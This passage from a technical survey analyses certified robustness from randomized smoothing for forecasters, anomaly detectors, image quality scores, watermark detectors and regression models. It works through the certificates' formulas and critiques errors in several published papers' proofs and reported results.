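Only the forecast for the unaltered history has to be normally distributed. For example, let m = 100 units, s = 20, σ = 10 and ε = 5. Then no quantile can move by more than 10 units, so the 90th percentile, originally about 126, stays between about 116 and 136.

For forecasts with two separate clusters, W₁ gives a more useful guarantee than the median. Suppose the smoothed forecast puts demand at 100 with probability 60% and at 300 with probability 40%. At ε/σ = 0.5, an attack could raise the probability of 300 to about 60%, so the certified interval for the median runs from 100 to 300. But the attack can move at most 20% of the probability across that distance of 200, so W₁ is at most about 39.

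### Forecasts that are uncertain anyway

The bound s/σ can be loose because s, the smoothed standard deviation, includes both the spread caused by noise in the history and the spread of the forecaster's own random draws, and the proof does not separate them. For the forecaster that predicts today's value with an error of 3, adding 1 to today's value shifts the whole forecast by exactly 1. At σ = 4, the bound is 5/4 = 1.25, which is close to the true sensitivity of 1. At σ = 1, s and the bound are both 3.16, although the true sensitivity is still 1.

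Median smoothing of one chosen quantile avoids this. The user computes the forecaster's 90th percentile for each noisy history and takes the median of the results. In the example, that percentile is always today's value plus 3.8, so its spread comes only from the noise, and the certified sensitivity is exactly 1 at every noise level. The percentile is easy to compute one step ahead, where DeepAR outputs the distribution directly. For later steps, each noisy history needs many sample paths, so 100 histories with 100 paths each would require 10,000 paths.

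Sampling error also limits what a user can certify from the usual 100 paths. At 99.9% confidence, the upper limit for the median is finite only for ε up to 1.5σ, and the upper limit for the 90th percentile only for ε up to 0.22σ. Certifying W₁ requires an assumption about the tails, however many paths the user draws, because W₁, like an average, depends on rare values that a sample can miss.

### The condition on the tails

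Yoon and colleagues supply such an assumption. They require a single function t(r) with a finite integral such that, for every possible history x,

P(|f(x)| ≥ r) ≤ t(r).

The probability of large values must therefore fall quickly enough, with a single bound that holds for all inputs. Bounding the forecast's mean and variance is sufficient. If, for every input, the mean is at most M in absolute value and the variance is at most V, then P(|f(x)| ≥ r) is at most (M² + V)/r², which has a finite integral over large r. Normal and negative binomial forecasts meet this condition if their parameters are bounded, as do Student's t forecasts with more than two degrees of freedom.

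The condition plays the same role as the bounded outputs that mean smoothing needs. For a deterministic forecaster, P(|f(x)| ≥ r) is either 0 or 1, so t(r) can have a finite integral only if the outputs have a fixed limit, which makes the two requirements identical. A random forecaster can output values of any size, provided that large ones are rare.

Many sensible forecasters have no limit on the mean that holds for all histories, because doubling every past value doubles their forecast. Theorem 1 may still give a finite sensitivity at a particular history, as it does for the forecaster that repeats today's value.

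### A local rate and a loose global constant

Theorem 1 alone guarantees nothing for a perturbation of a definite size, since it describes only the limit as δ approaches zero. Yoon and colleagues' Corollary 4 covers every size by proving that W₁ is at most Cε, where

C = (1/σ) · ∫₀^∞ t(r) dr · E‖Z₁‖.

Z₁ is a standard normal vector with one coordinate for each past value. Its average length grows roughly as the square root of the number of past values, so the guarantee is weaker for a forecaster that uses more past data.

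The constant C can be too large to use. Suppose the mean forecast never exceeds 100 units in size and its standard deviation never exceeds 20. The integral of t is then about 204, even if t is the smaller of 1 and the bound on P(|f(x)| ≥ r) above. With 120 past values, the average length of Z₁ is 10.9. At σ = 10, C is about 223, so the corollary limits the change in the forecast to about 1,100 units for a perturbation of length 5. Two forecasts within the assumed limits can never be more than 204 apart, so the corollary adds no information for perturbations longer than about 0.9 units. By contrast, the finite version for a normal forecast gave a limit of 10 at ε = 5.

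Yoon and colleagues point out that C could be smaller. Much of the excess comes from one step of the proof, which replaces δ·z with the product of the two vectors' lengths. Only the part of the noise in the direction of δ affects δ·z, and its average size is 0.8 whatever the length of the history. Using 0.8 in place of 10.9 lowers C from 223 to about 16.

### A corrupted new observation

Forecasts also change when new data arrives. A shop might forecast sales for the next two weeks on Sunday and update the forecast on Monday evening. If a faulty till records ten times Monday's true sales, the forecast for the remaining days could rise sharply.

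Yoon and colleagues compare the old and new forecasts for the same days. They measure the perturbation as the distance between the new observation and the model's earlier prediction of it. Their defence leaves the original history unchanged and adds noise to every later value, including the new observation and the forecasts that the model reuses as input. At each step, it runs the forecaster many times with different noise and feeds back the average.

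Under the same tail condition, the change in the forecast is provably at most a constant times the size of the perturbation. But the constant can grow quickly with the forecast horizon, because each forecast becomes an input to the next. If each step on its own has a constant of 1, the bound doubles with each step and reaches 512 times the perturbation by the tenth.

A stable forecast is also not always better, because stability is desirable only to the extent that the new observation is wrong. If Monday's sales really did rise tenfold, the forecast should change.

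### What smoothing and noisy training each contributed

The experiments use DeepAR on four benchmarks: daily series from the M4 forecasting competition, daily exchange rates, hourly traffic and hourly electricity consumption. The attack searches for a change to the history that moves the forecast for a chosen step. The size of the change is measured by its relative length √Σ(δᵢ/xᵢ)², where xᵢ is the i-th past value and δᵢ is the change to it. A limit of 1 lets the attacker double one past value, or change each of the 56 values in an M4 history by 13%.

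Yoon and colleagues also tested training on noisy data, which requires retraining the model and gives no certificate by itself. They set the training noise to 10% of each value and the smoothing noise to 50%, except on Electricity, where the smoothing noise was 10%. The table shows the normalized deviation (the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the true values) at the last forecast step, averaged over ten runs.

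| Dataset | Attack limit | Neither defence | Smoothing | Noisy training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4-Daily | No attack | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| M4-Daily | 1.0 | 0.376 | 0.327 | 0.219 | 0.194 |
| Exchange Rate | No attack | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| Exchange Rate | 1.0 | 0.210 | 0.192 | 0.117 | 0.099 |
| Traffic | No attack | 0.183 | 0.229 | 0.179 | 0.213 |
| Traffic | 1.0 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.378 | 0.348 |
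| Electricity | No attack | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Electricity | 1.0 | 0.403 | 0.401 | 0.306 | 0.307 |

Under attack, noisy training reduced the error more than smoothing did on every dataset. Noisy training reduced it by 13% on Traffic and by 24% to 44% on the others. Smoothing alone reduced it by 9% to 13% on three datasets and barely changed it on Electricity. Smoothing a model already trained with noise reduced the error by a further 8% to 15% on the same three datasets.

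The ranking of the methods changed under the strongest attacks. At a limit of 1.4 on M4-Daily, noisy training raised the error from 0.442 to 0.493, while smoothing alone lowered it to 0.392. Smoothing can also increase the error when there is no attack, as it did by a quarter on Traffic. At the last step on that dataset, smoothing became worthwhile only once the attack limit reached 0.6.

The test with a corrupted observation measures the relative change between the old and new forecasts. When Yoon and colleagues doubled the new value on M4-Daily, the undefended forecast changed by 27%. Smoothing with noise on future steps reduced this to 18.5%, and noisy training reduced it to 9.7%. Using both gave 9.9%, so smoothing did not improve the model trained with noise. With a tenfold value, the changes were 72% without a defence, 68% with smoothing, 62% with noisy training and 60% with both. When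 the new observation was correct, smoothing made the forecast less consistent, raising the change from 0.7% to 3.7%. The published error bars for this test are doubtful because the trained and untrained models have identical standard deviations in every row.

These figures measure the damage from particular attacks and are not certified bounds, so a stronger attack might do more damage. They also cover only the point forecast, although the theory covers the whole distribution. At an attack limit of 1 and σ = 0.5, ε/σ is 2, so a certificate would guarantee only that the median stays between the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles of the smoothed forecast. On Electricity, ε/σ is 10, which is far too large to certify with any practical number of paths.

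The certificate also doesn't quite fit the smoothing in the attack experiment, where the noise on each value is proportional to the value itself. If an attacker doubles a past value, the noise on it doubles too. The theorem assumes the noise has the same spread around the original and altered histories, so the defender would have to scale it using the original history, which they don't have. For series with only positive values, adding noise to the logarithms would solve this. Yoon and colleagues' theory already allows this, with the perturbation also measured in logarithms.

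### Attacks through related series

Some forecasters predict several related series together, such as traffic in neighbouring lanes. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, showed that an attacker can change such a forecaster's prediction for one series by altering only the others. They attacked DeepVAR, a version of DeepAR for several series, with ten series at a time.

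The weighted quantile loss measures the damage by scoring the errors of nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9, relative to the true values. On the Electricity dataset, altering one series other than the target raised the loss by 20%, and altering five doubled it. These changes are large, since each altered value could move by up to half of the largest value in the history. The attack is hard to notice mainly because it leaves the target series untouched.

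Their certificate bounds the change in the probability that all d series stay at or below chosen thresholds. For any thresholds and any perturbation of length ε, the change is at most √d·ε/σ. With ten series and ε/σ = 0.5, this limit is 1.58, which is useless because a probability cannot change by more than 1. The factor √d is unnecessary, because the bound on yes-or-no events limits the change to 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1 for any number of series, which is 0.20 in this example.

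Unlike the W₁ certificate, this guarantee needs no condition on the tails, but it doesn't limit how far values move. If an attack shifts 1% of the probability from 100 to 1 million, the probability of exceeding any given threshold changes by at most 0.01, yet the mean rises by about 10,000.

The printed smoothing algorithm doesn't match the theorem either. It averages the sampled forecasts, which shrinks the distribution towards a single point, while the theorem applies to the mixture.

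Liu, Park and colleagues smoothed only models that had been trained with noise, so the fair comparison for smoothing is with noisy training alone. They also tested mini-max training, in which the forecaster trains against an attacker that keeps adapting to it. The table shows the weighted quantile loss when the attacker could alter all the other series and chose the changes by a fixed rule. The Taxi dataset contains counts of New York taxi rides, and Wiki contains page views.

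| Dataset | No defence | Noisy training | Noisy training and smoothing | Mini-max training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Electricity | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Taxi | 2.56 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.24 |
| Wiki | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

Smoothing made almost no difference here. Its effect varied more against a second attack that alters randomly chosen series. With nine series altered on Wiki, smoothing lowered the loss from 0.51 to 0.27, but with seven altered on Electricity, it raised the loss from 0.83 to 1.01. There is therefore little support for the claim that smoothing is more robust than noisy training alone. Mini-max training did best in all four rows of the table, but it has no certificate.

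### Anomaly scores when the timing shifts

Euclidean distance is a poor measure of some changes to a time series. If a spike of height 5 arrives one step late, the Euclidean distance between the old and new series is √50, or about 7.1, although their shapes are the same. Dynamic time warping stretches and compresses the time axis to align the two series as well as possible, then measures the remaining difference, which is zero for the late spike.

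Liu, Alpcan and colleagues certify anomaly detectors against changes of limited warping distance. A detector raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold, and they replace the score with its median under noise. The percentile theorem gives a Euclidean radius r within which the median stays on the same side of the threshold. They then need a warping distance e small enough that every series within e of the original also lies within r of it.

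They use a band around the original series, bounded at each step by its highest and lowest values within a few steps on either side. The warping distance to any other series is at least the length of the part that sticks out of this band. Let R be the Euclidean length of the band's largest deviations from the original at each step, and M the largest of these deviations. If r is at most R, a series could leave the Euclidean ball without leaving the band, so the input gets no certificate. Otherwise, the paper gives the radius

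e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M.

A simple case shows that this formula is wrong. For a series that rises by 0.1 at each of 50 steps, with a band that looks one step to either side and r = 1, R is 0.71, M is 0.1 and the formula gives e = 0.61. Raising the first 49 values by 0.143 each produces a series at a Euclidean distance of 1.001, just outside the certified ball. But each raised value is close to the next value of the original, so the warping distance is only 0.33, which is below e. The certificate therefore rules out a different verdict on the new series, yet a detector whose score rises in the direction of this change could give one.

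The proof wrongly assumes that the worst series leaves the band at only one step. A series that leaves the band slightly at every step is further from the original for the same excess. The corrected radius is r − R, or 0.29 here.

Some of the published radii must be wrong for another reason. With σ = 0.5, 1,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, r can be at most 1.23, and the warping radius cannot exceed r. But the paper reports radii of up to 2.35 at these settings.

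The faulty formula does not affect the share of inputs with any certificate, because both versions require only that r exceed R. Across three detectors and eight datasets, this share ranged from 11% to almost 100%. Longer inputs and wider bands reduced it. In one test with 200-step inputs, widening the band from two steps on either side to ten reduced the share from 49% to 33%.

Liu, Alpcan and colleagues also attacked the detectors with changes of warping distance up to 1. On one dataset, the undefended detector's F1-score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.68 to 0.08. Their smoothed detector scored 0.95 under attack, compared with 0.76 for a detector smoothed to give a Euclidean certificate. This gain must come from differences in the smoothing itself, perhaps the use of the median or the denoiser they run before the detector. They credit the warping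 certificate, but computing a certificate does not change what a detector outputs.

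## Image quality scores and watermark checks: certifying a single number

An image quality score or a watermark check is a single number, like an anomaly score, so median smoothing can certify it without matching boxes or grouping possible futures.

### Why someone would attack a quality score

An image quality model predicts how people would rate a picture. Full-reference models compare a processed image with the original, while no-reference models score an image on its own. *Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons to fool such a model. Some search engines, such as Microsoft Bing, use quality scores to rank images. Public benchmarks use them to compare compression and denoising software, so a developer can rank higher without improving any pictures. The video encoder libaom has a setting that sharpens frames to raise their score on VMAF, a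 widely used quality model.

These attackers only want to raise the score. A benchmark organiser therefore needs only the upper limit of the certified interval.

### Noise on the image

In *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024) applied median smoothing to five no-reference models, using 2,000 noisy copies of each image. They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 when the scores and human ratings rank images in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

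Noise is especially harmful here because it is a quality defect. At σ = 0.18, plain median smoothing lowered the rank correlation on the KonIQ photographs by 0.38. A small denoiser, trained partly to preserve people's ranking of the images, reduced this drop to 0.085. The table shows results with this denoiser, averaged over the five models.

| Dataset | Interval width at ε = 0.06, σ = 0.12 | Loss of correlation | Interval width at ε = 0.36, σ = 0.18 | Loss of correlation |
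|---|---|---|---|---|
| KonIQ | 0.96% of the score range | 0.061 | 4.29% | 0.085 |
| CLIVE | 1.60% | 0.022 | 7.06% | 0.037 |
| SPAQ | 1.48% | 0.014 | 6.28% | 0.023 |

The intervals are narrow because the noisy scores lie close together. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the KonIQ widths correspond to a standard deviation of only about 1% of the range. For a score in the middle of the range, the basic certificate for averages would give an interval covering 38% of the range at ε/σ = 0.5 and 95% at ε/σ = 2.

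An attack of length 0.36 on 100 KonIQ photographs raised the undefended models' scores by an average of 5.0% of the range. The certificate for the smoothed models limits the rise to 2.1% on average, less than half as much. The same altered images raised the smoothed scores by only 0.14%, but this is weak evidence of how loose the certificate is, because the attack targeted the undefended models.

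Whether a 4% interval is narrow enough depends on the decision. A streaming service that rejects images scoring below 40 out of 100 can safely accept one with a smoothed score of 60. But a benchmark cannot reliably rank two compression methods whose average scores differ by one point. Testing more images does not help, because a developer can raise all their scores at once.

The certified perturbations are as tiny as those on MS-COCO. A perturbation of length 0.36 amounts to about 0.12 of a grey level per colour value. Gushchin and colleagues tested median smoothing against 14 kinds of attack, using ten images for each. The certificates limited the change in score within the certified radius to about 1.3% of the range, but the attacks moved the smoothed scores by 10% to 13%, so many of them must have gone well beyond that radius.

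### Noise on the features

*FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) avoids degrading the image by adding noise to its features instead of its pixels. The quality model's backbone, a large network, turns the image into features, and a small added module compresses these into 512 numbers between 0 and 1. The method makes 2,000 noisy copies of these numbers by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_f, then runs a small scoring network on each copy. The median of the results is the quality score. The backbone, which does most of the computation, runs only once.

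The percentile theorem applies directly to the scoring network, which takes the features as input, with ε_f as the limit on how far an attack can move them. FS-IQA sets ε_f equal to σ_f, so the percentile levels are always 15.9% and 84.1%.

Attackers change pixels, however, so the user also needs to know how far a change to the image can move the features. Let B be the function that turns an image into the 512 numbers. Its Jacobian J(x) lists how fast each feature changes with each colour value at the image x. The spectral norm ‖J(x)‖₂ is the largest factor by which B can amplify a very small change to x. FS-IQA takes the certified image radius to be

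ε_x = σ_f / ‖J(x)‖₂.

With σ_f = 0.25 and a norm of 5, for example, the radius is 0.05.

This formula would be exact if B were linear, but a neural network's Jacobian varies between images, and the formula uses only its value at x. Suppose that moving the image a distance t in some direction changes one feature by 5t + 50t² and leaves the others alone. If no other direction has a steeper slope at x, the norm is 5 and the formula again gives a radius of 0.05. But a move of 0.05 changes the feature by 0.375, which is 1.5 times σ_f. The correct percentile levels are then 6.7% and 93.3%, so the reported interval may be too narrow. FS-IQA's intervals are therefore estimates, although the paper calls them guarantees.

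The error can be largest when the norm is very small, because the formula then gives a very large radius. FS-IQA abstains if the norm is below 0.001, which happened for 1.5% of images. With σ_f = 0.5, a norm just above that threshold would still give a radius of almost 500, about two thirds of the distance between an all-black and an all-white image.

### What a valid feature certificate needs

A proof needs a limit on the amplification throughout the ball around x. In other words, it needs a Lipschitz constant L for which

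‖B(x + δ) − B(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

for every allowed δ. The image radius is then ε_f/L.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that most standard networks have a Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper bound, but it is usually far above the true value. If each of 50 layers could amplify a change by a factor of 1.5, the product would be about 640 million and the certified radius would be practically zero.

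A designer can instead build the network from layers that never amplify a change, so that L is at most 1. LipSim, a full-reference quality model from 2023, takes this approach, but *Stochastic BIQA* notes that the design restrictions reduce accuracy.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* needs no Lipschitz constant for the original network, because it adds noise to the image and averages the resulting features. If the noisy features have a robustness score of 0.95 and ε/σ is 0.5, the cosine similarity between the clean features and the smoothed features under attack cannot fall below about 0.75. But the backbone has to process every noisy copy, so the method lacks FS-IQA's main advantage.

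### Accuracy and speed

The table compares the methods on KonIQ-10k, with results averaged over three no-reference models. The correlations are with human ratings, and the times are for one image.

| Method | Correlation at σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | Time without certificate | Time with certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, noise on image | 0.66 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 3.8 s | 4.2 s |
| Median, standard denoiser | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 7.4 s | 7.9 s |
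| Median, denoiser from *Stochastic BIQA* | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.4 s | 7.9 s |
| FS-IQA | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.033 s | 6.9 s |

On Kadid-10k, with three full-reference models, FS-IQA's correlation stayed between 0.89 and 0.90 as σ rose, while that of the method from *Stochastic BIQA* fell from 0.78 to 0.49. Replacing the median with a mean or a trimmed mean did not visibly change the correlations on either dataset, so the reason to prefer the median here is its certificate rather than its accuracy.

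The comparison favors FS-IQA, because equal values of σ do not mean equal protection. If the feature module's outputs were all half as large, the same σ_f would give twice the image radius. A fair test would fix the image radius and compare correlation and interval width, but *FS-IQA* reports interval widths only for its own method, in a graph. FS-IQA also trains its scoring network on human ratings, whereas plain median smoothing leaves the original model unchanged.

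The large speedup applies only to scores without a certificate. Computing the Jacobian, which has about 300 million entries for a 384 × 512 image, takes most of the 6.9 seconds. Users who don't need a certificate have other options, such as *BiRQA*, a full-reference model from 2026 that uses adversarial training. Adversarial training raised its rank correlation on Kadid-10k from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84 under attacks it had not seen in training.

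### Watermarks as hidden bit strings

Companies that run image generators can hide a watermark in each picture so that software can later recognise it as AI-generated. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, use an encoder that hides a fixed string of 30 bits in the picture and a decoder that reads 30 bits from any picture. The detector calculates the share of decoded bits that match the fixed string and reports a watermark if the share is at least 0.83, which takes 25 matches.

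A photograph without a watermark matches about half of the bits by chance. If each bit were a coin toss, about 1.6 in 10,000 such photographs would match at least 25 bits. Jiang and colleagues quote a slightly lower rate of under one in 10,000.

A removal attack changes a generated picture so that it passes as a photograph. A forgery attack adds the watermark to a real photograph, perhaps so that people dismiss it as fake.

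### One limit for each attack

Jiang and colleagues take the share of matching bits as the base model's output and report its median over the noisy copies. If the lower percentile limit is at least 0.83 for a marked image, no perturbation of length up to ε can remove the watermark. If the upper limit is below 0.83 for an unmarked image, no such perturbation can forge the watermark.

The interval's position matters more than its width. A marked image with limits of 25 and 30 matches is safe from watermark removal, while one with limits of 24 and 26 is not. An unmarked image with a median of 15 matches is still open to forgery if its upper limit is 26.

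Because only one side of the interval matters, the user can calculate the radius directly without computing the interval, as *TrajRS* does for pedestrian paths. If a share q of the noisy copies falls on the correct side of the threshold, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(q), or 0.23 at σ = 0.1 and q = 0.99. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) uses the same formula for perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that identify copies of known images. For one hash, its defence increased the average certified radius from 0.13 to 0.30.

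Some detectors require checking both limits. In their attack experiments, Jiang and colleagues used a two-tailed detector, which reports a watermark when unusually many or unusually few bits match. An unmarked image is therefore safe from being flagged only if its lower limit is high enough and its upper limit is low enough.

### Certified error rates

The tests used 1,000 watermarked and 1,000 unwatermarked images for each of three generators, Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E. All images were 128 × 128 pixels, and each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.1. The certified false negative rate is the share of watermarked images whose lower limit is below the threshold. The certified false positive rate is the share of unwatermarked images whose upper limit reaches it.

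Jiang and colleagues plot both rates against the radius but do not tabulate them. Both rise with the radius, and the settings determine the radius by which they must reach 100%. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, sampling cannot certify anything beyond a radius of about 0.32. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, alters each colour value by 0.37 of a grey level.

The printed formula for the upper limit contains the same summation error as the one from Chiang and colleagues. As a result, it still returns the largest sampled value beyond the 0.32 ceiling, where that value is no longer a valid limit at the stated confidence.

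Training the encoder and decoder with noise greatly reduced the certified false negative rate and slightly reduced the false positive rate, while the watermark's visible effect on the images stayed about the same. Lowering the detection threshold makes a watermark harder to remove but easier to forge. For a different watermark, BitMark, *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) found that no threshold fully prevents both attacks, because the detection scores after removal and after forgery overlap.

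Smoothing also helped against changes too large to certify. As JPEG compression became stronger, the original detector's false negative rate rose to 25%, while the smoothed detector's stayed near zero.

### The median against a vote on each bit

Jiang and colleagues also smoothed each bit separately, taking a majority vote over the noisy copies and counting the correct bits that no allowed perturbation could flip. Median smoothing gave lower certified error rates than this bitwise method for both removal and forgery. They attribute the difference to correlations between the bits, which smoothing each bit separately doesn't account for.

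Suppose, for example, that the decoder misreads exactly three bits in every noisy copy, but a different three each time, so that each bit is right in 90% of the copies. At σ = 0.1, the vote on each bit is certified only up to a radius of 0.128. Beyond that, the certificate doesn't rule out a single perturbation that flips all 30 bits. But every copy has 27 matches, so the median match count is certified up to the sampling limit of 0.32. If the bits instead fail independently, 93% of the copies have at least 25 matches, and the median's certified radius is only 0.145.

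Voting can also certify a larger radius than the median. If the decoder reads every bit correctly in 90% of the copies and outputs random bits for the rest, each bit is right 95% of the time. The radius is then 0.164 for voting and 0.128 for the median.

Voting on each bit also recovers the hidden string, whereas the median gives only the share of bits that match a known string. An operator who hides a different string for each customer needs the bits to trace a picture to its source. *MARCO* (2026), a watermark for AI-generated protein structures, certifies each bit by majority vote.

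## Ages and rotation angles: median smoothing against newer regression certificates

Since 2024, researchers have published several other certificates for models that output a single number. Their test cases include networks that estimate how far a handwritten digit has been rotated or a person's age from a photograph. The certificates differ in what they guarantee as well as in how tight they are, so a larger certified radius is not always better. In the formulas below, R is the length of the perturbation and ε is the shift allowed in the output.

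### The chance of landing in an accepted region

Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, start from a region of acceptable outputs, such as ages from 34 to 46, and a probability P that the user chooses. The certificate guarantees that the output lands in the region with probability at least P for every perturbation up to length R. For a single run of the base model on one noisy copy, the radius is

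R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)),

where p_A is the probability of an acceptable output when nobody has altered the input. This is the bound on yes-or-no events, solved for the distance. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and P = 0.9, R is 0.26. The user estimates p_A with the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion.

*RS-Reg* also certifies the average of many noisy outputs, provided their range is known. If that range is loose, the certificate for the average can be worse than the one for a single run.

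Later that year, Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, replaced the average with a trimmed mean, which needs no output range. Their α-smoothing trims all n noisy outputs together, so α = 0 gives mean smoothing and α near one half gives median smoothing. Figueiredo and colleagues later applied it separately to each group of predicted paths.

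Suppose that each noisy output is acceptable with probability at least q, even under attack. The trimmed mean is then acceptable with probability at least

Σ C(n, k)(1 − q)ᵏ qⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to k = αn (rounded to a whole number).

This is the probability that at most αn outputs fall outside the region, few enough for trimming to remove them all. With 50 copies and q = 0.9, the guaranteed probability is 0.5% without trimming, 62% at α = 0.1, 94% at α = 0.15 and 99% at α = 0.2. Trimming too little therefore gives a weaker guarantee than running the model once, which gives 90%.

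To find the radius, the user solves for the q at which the sum equals P and substitutes it for P in the formula for R. With n = 5,000 and P = 0.9, this subtracts 0.41σ from σΦ⁻¹(p_A) at α = 0.35, but only 0.05σ at α = 0.49. The largest radii therefore come from trimming almost down to the median. The guarantee also covers the prediction that the user computes from n copies, whereas the percentile theorem covers the true median and needs a small extension to cover a sampled one.

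Rekavandi and colleagues tested α-smoothing on a network that estimates a camera's position from its image. Trimming lowered what they call the certified median error in all three outdoor scenes. This figure adds a fixed penalty of 1.5 metres to an image's measured error whenever the perturbation exceeds the certified radius, so it is not a bound on the error. The confidence level for p_A was only 75%, with 100 noisy copies per image.

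### Where the region is centred

Both papers define the region around the true value y, which is unknown when the model is in use. Rekavandi and colleagues also write that the user sets the region around f(x), the base model's output on the input without noise. That output is known in use, but it is not the number the smoothed model reports.

Suppose the base model estimates an age of 40, and the region is 34 to 46. If the smoothed model reports 45, an attack could lower its answer to 34, a change of 11 years, without violating the certificate. If the smoothed model reports 48, there is no certificate, however stable that answer is.

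Zhang and Frank object that moving the region to the smoothed prediction would invalidate the guarantee, because the same random samples would then determine both the region and the share of outputs inside it. This is true of the published algorithm, but the user can easily fix it by computing the region's centre from one batch of noisy copies and estimating p_A from a fresh batch. Cohen and colleagues split their samples this way for classifiers, choosing the label with one batch and certifying it with another.

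Percentile limits avoid the problem because the user does not choose a region in advance. They are also tighter than α-smoothing for the median. The α-smoothing proof counts all unacceptable outputs together, as if they could all be on one side. But the median rises above the region only if half of the outputs do, and outputs below the region do not help the attacker raise it. If a quarter of the outputs lie above the region and a quarter below, α-smoothing certifies nothing, while the percentile theorem gives a radius of 0.67σ.

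### A certificate for the average from its variance

Zhang and Frank certify the average of the noisy outputs and centre the guarantee on that average. Their simplest certificate needs only the variance C of the noisy outputs. The smoothed prediction moves by less than ε for every perturbation shorter than

R = σ√(log(1 + ε²/C)),

where log is the natural logarithm.

The derivation compares the noise densities before and after the attack. If w is the ratio of the new density to the old one, minus 1, then the change in the average output equals the average, over the original noise, of w times the output's deviation from its mean. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this change by √C times the standard deviation of w, which is √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1) for Gaussian noise. Setting this bound equal to ε and solving for R gives the formula.

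The worst case is a model whose output is proportional to w, so it grows exponentially in the direction of the attack. With σ = 0.25, an output standard deviation of 5 and an allowed shift of 10, the certified radius is 0.317. This model's output is never more than 2.5 below its average, but about one noisy copy in 740 gives a value at least 48 above it, and an attack makes such high values more common.

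### Adding the gradient

Few real models look like that, and the gradient G of the smoothed model helps rule out such cases. G is the rate at which the average output changes with each input coordinate. The user can estimate it without looking inside the network, since it equals the average of the output times the noise, divided by σ².

The certificate splits the model's behaviour into two parts. One is a straight-line trend with slope G, which moves the average by exactly G·δ under a perturbation δ. This trend accounts for σ²‖G‖² of the variance, so only C − σ²‖G‖² is left for everything else. The other part of the shift comes from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to this remaining variance and to w without its own straight-line part. The largest possible shift is

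R‖G‖ + √(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

The second term depends only on the perturbation's length. The perturbation's direction affects only G·δ, which is largest when δ points along the gradient, so that is the worst perturbation. The formula therefore depends on the gradient's length but not its direction. Estimating that one length takes far fewer samples than estimating a separate slope for every pixel.

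There is no closed formula for the radius, so the user searches for the largest R that keeps the shift within ε.

A known output range tightens the bound further because it rules out the huge, rare outputs that the exponential worst case depends on. The worst-case model then follows the same kind of curve but flattens where it reaches either end of the range. The average now matters too, since it determines how much room the outputs have on each side. Zhang and Frank prove that the search still reduces to a function of one variable along the gradient, and they solve it numerically. If the measured variance is as large as the range permits, it adds no information, and if the gradient is also left out, the result is the certificate based on the average and range alone.

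### The same linear model under each certificate

A linear model is a fair test because its true radius is known. In the earlier linear example, with σ = 0.25 and an output standard deviation of 5, the shortest attack that moves the output by 10 has length 0.5. The base output, the average and the median are equal, so the choice of centre makes no difference.

| Certificate | Smoothed output | Certified radius |
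|---|---|---|
| Percentile limits | Median | 0.5 |
| α-smoothing, α near one half, many copies | Close to the median | 0.42 |
| Variance alone | Mean | 0.317 |
| Variance and gradient | Mean | 0.5 |

The percentile certificate equals the true radius, as it does for every linear model. α-smoothing gives a smaller radius because it counts both tails. The tails beyond a shift of 10 contain 4.6% of the outputs, so p_A is 0.954 and the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(0.954), is 0.42. The variance certificate is exact when it uses the gradient, because the linear trend accounts for all of the variance. Zhang and Frank prove that this happens only for linear models.

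The gradient is essential for certifying an average, but in this example it gives no advantage over the median. The gradient-based certificate is also sensitive to small departures from linearity. If the trend explains 90% of the variance instead of all of it, the certified radius for the average drops from 0.5 to 0.35, while the percentile radius stays at 0.5 as long as the outputs are normally distributed.

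Sampling error has a similar effect. With 5,000 noisy copies and 90% confidence, the upper limit for a variance of 25 is typically about 26. Even with the exact gradient, the extra unit of variance reduces the radius to 0.38. The percentile certificate still reaches about 0.48 with the same number of copies and confidence.

Using the gradient can certify a larger radius than using percentiles when the allowed shift is small and the average is locally flat. Suppose the noisy outputs are again normal with standard deviation 5, but the gradient is zero and the allowed shift is only 1. The percentile radius is 0.05, because the percentile bound has to cover the case where all the outputs move together. A zero gradient rules out that case, so the radius for the average is 0.13.

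### Rotated digits

Zhang and Frank compared their certificate with α-smoothing on 100 rotated images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 × 28 pixels. The allowed shift was 10°. For each method, they tried five noise levels from 0.06 to 0.75 and chose the one with the largest mean certified radius.

The new certificate, which uses the variance, gradient and range, had a mean radius of 0.210 at σ = 0.75, compared with 0.120 for α-smoothing at σ = 0.06. Perturbations of these sizes, spread evenly over the image, change each pixel by 1.9 and 1.1 grey levels respectively. The new certificate had a larger radius on 94 images, including six for which α-smoothing gave no certificate. Without the gradient, its mean radius was 0.090.

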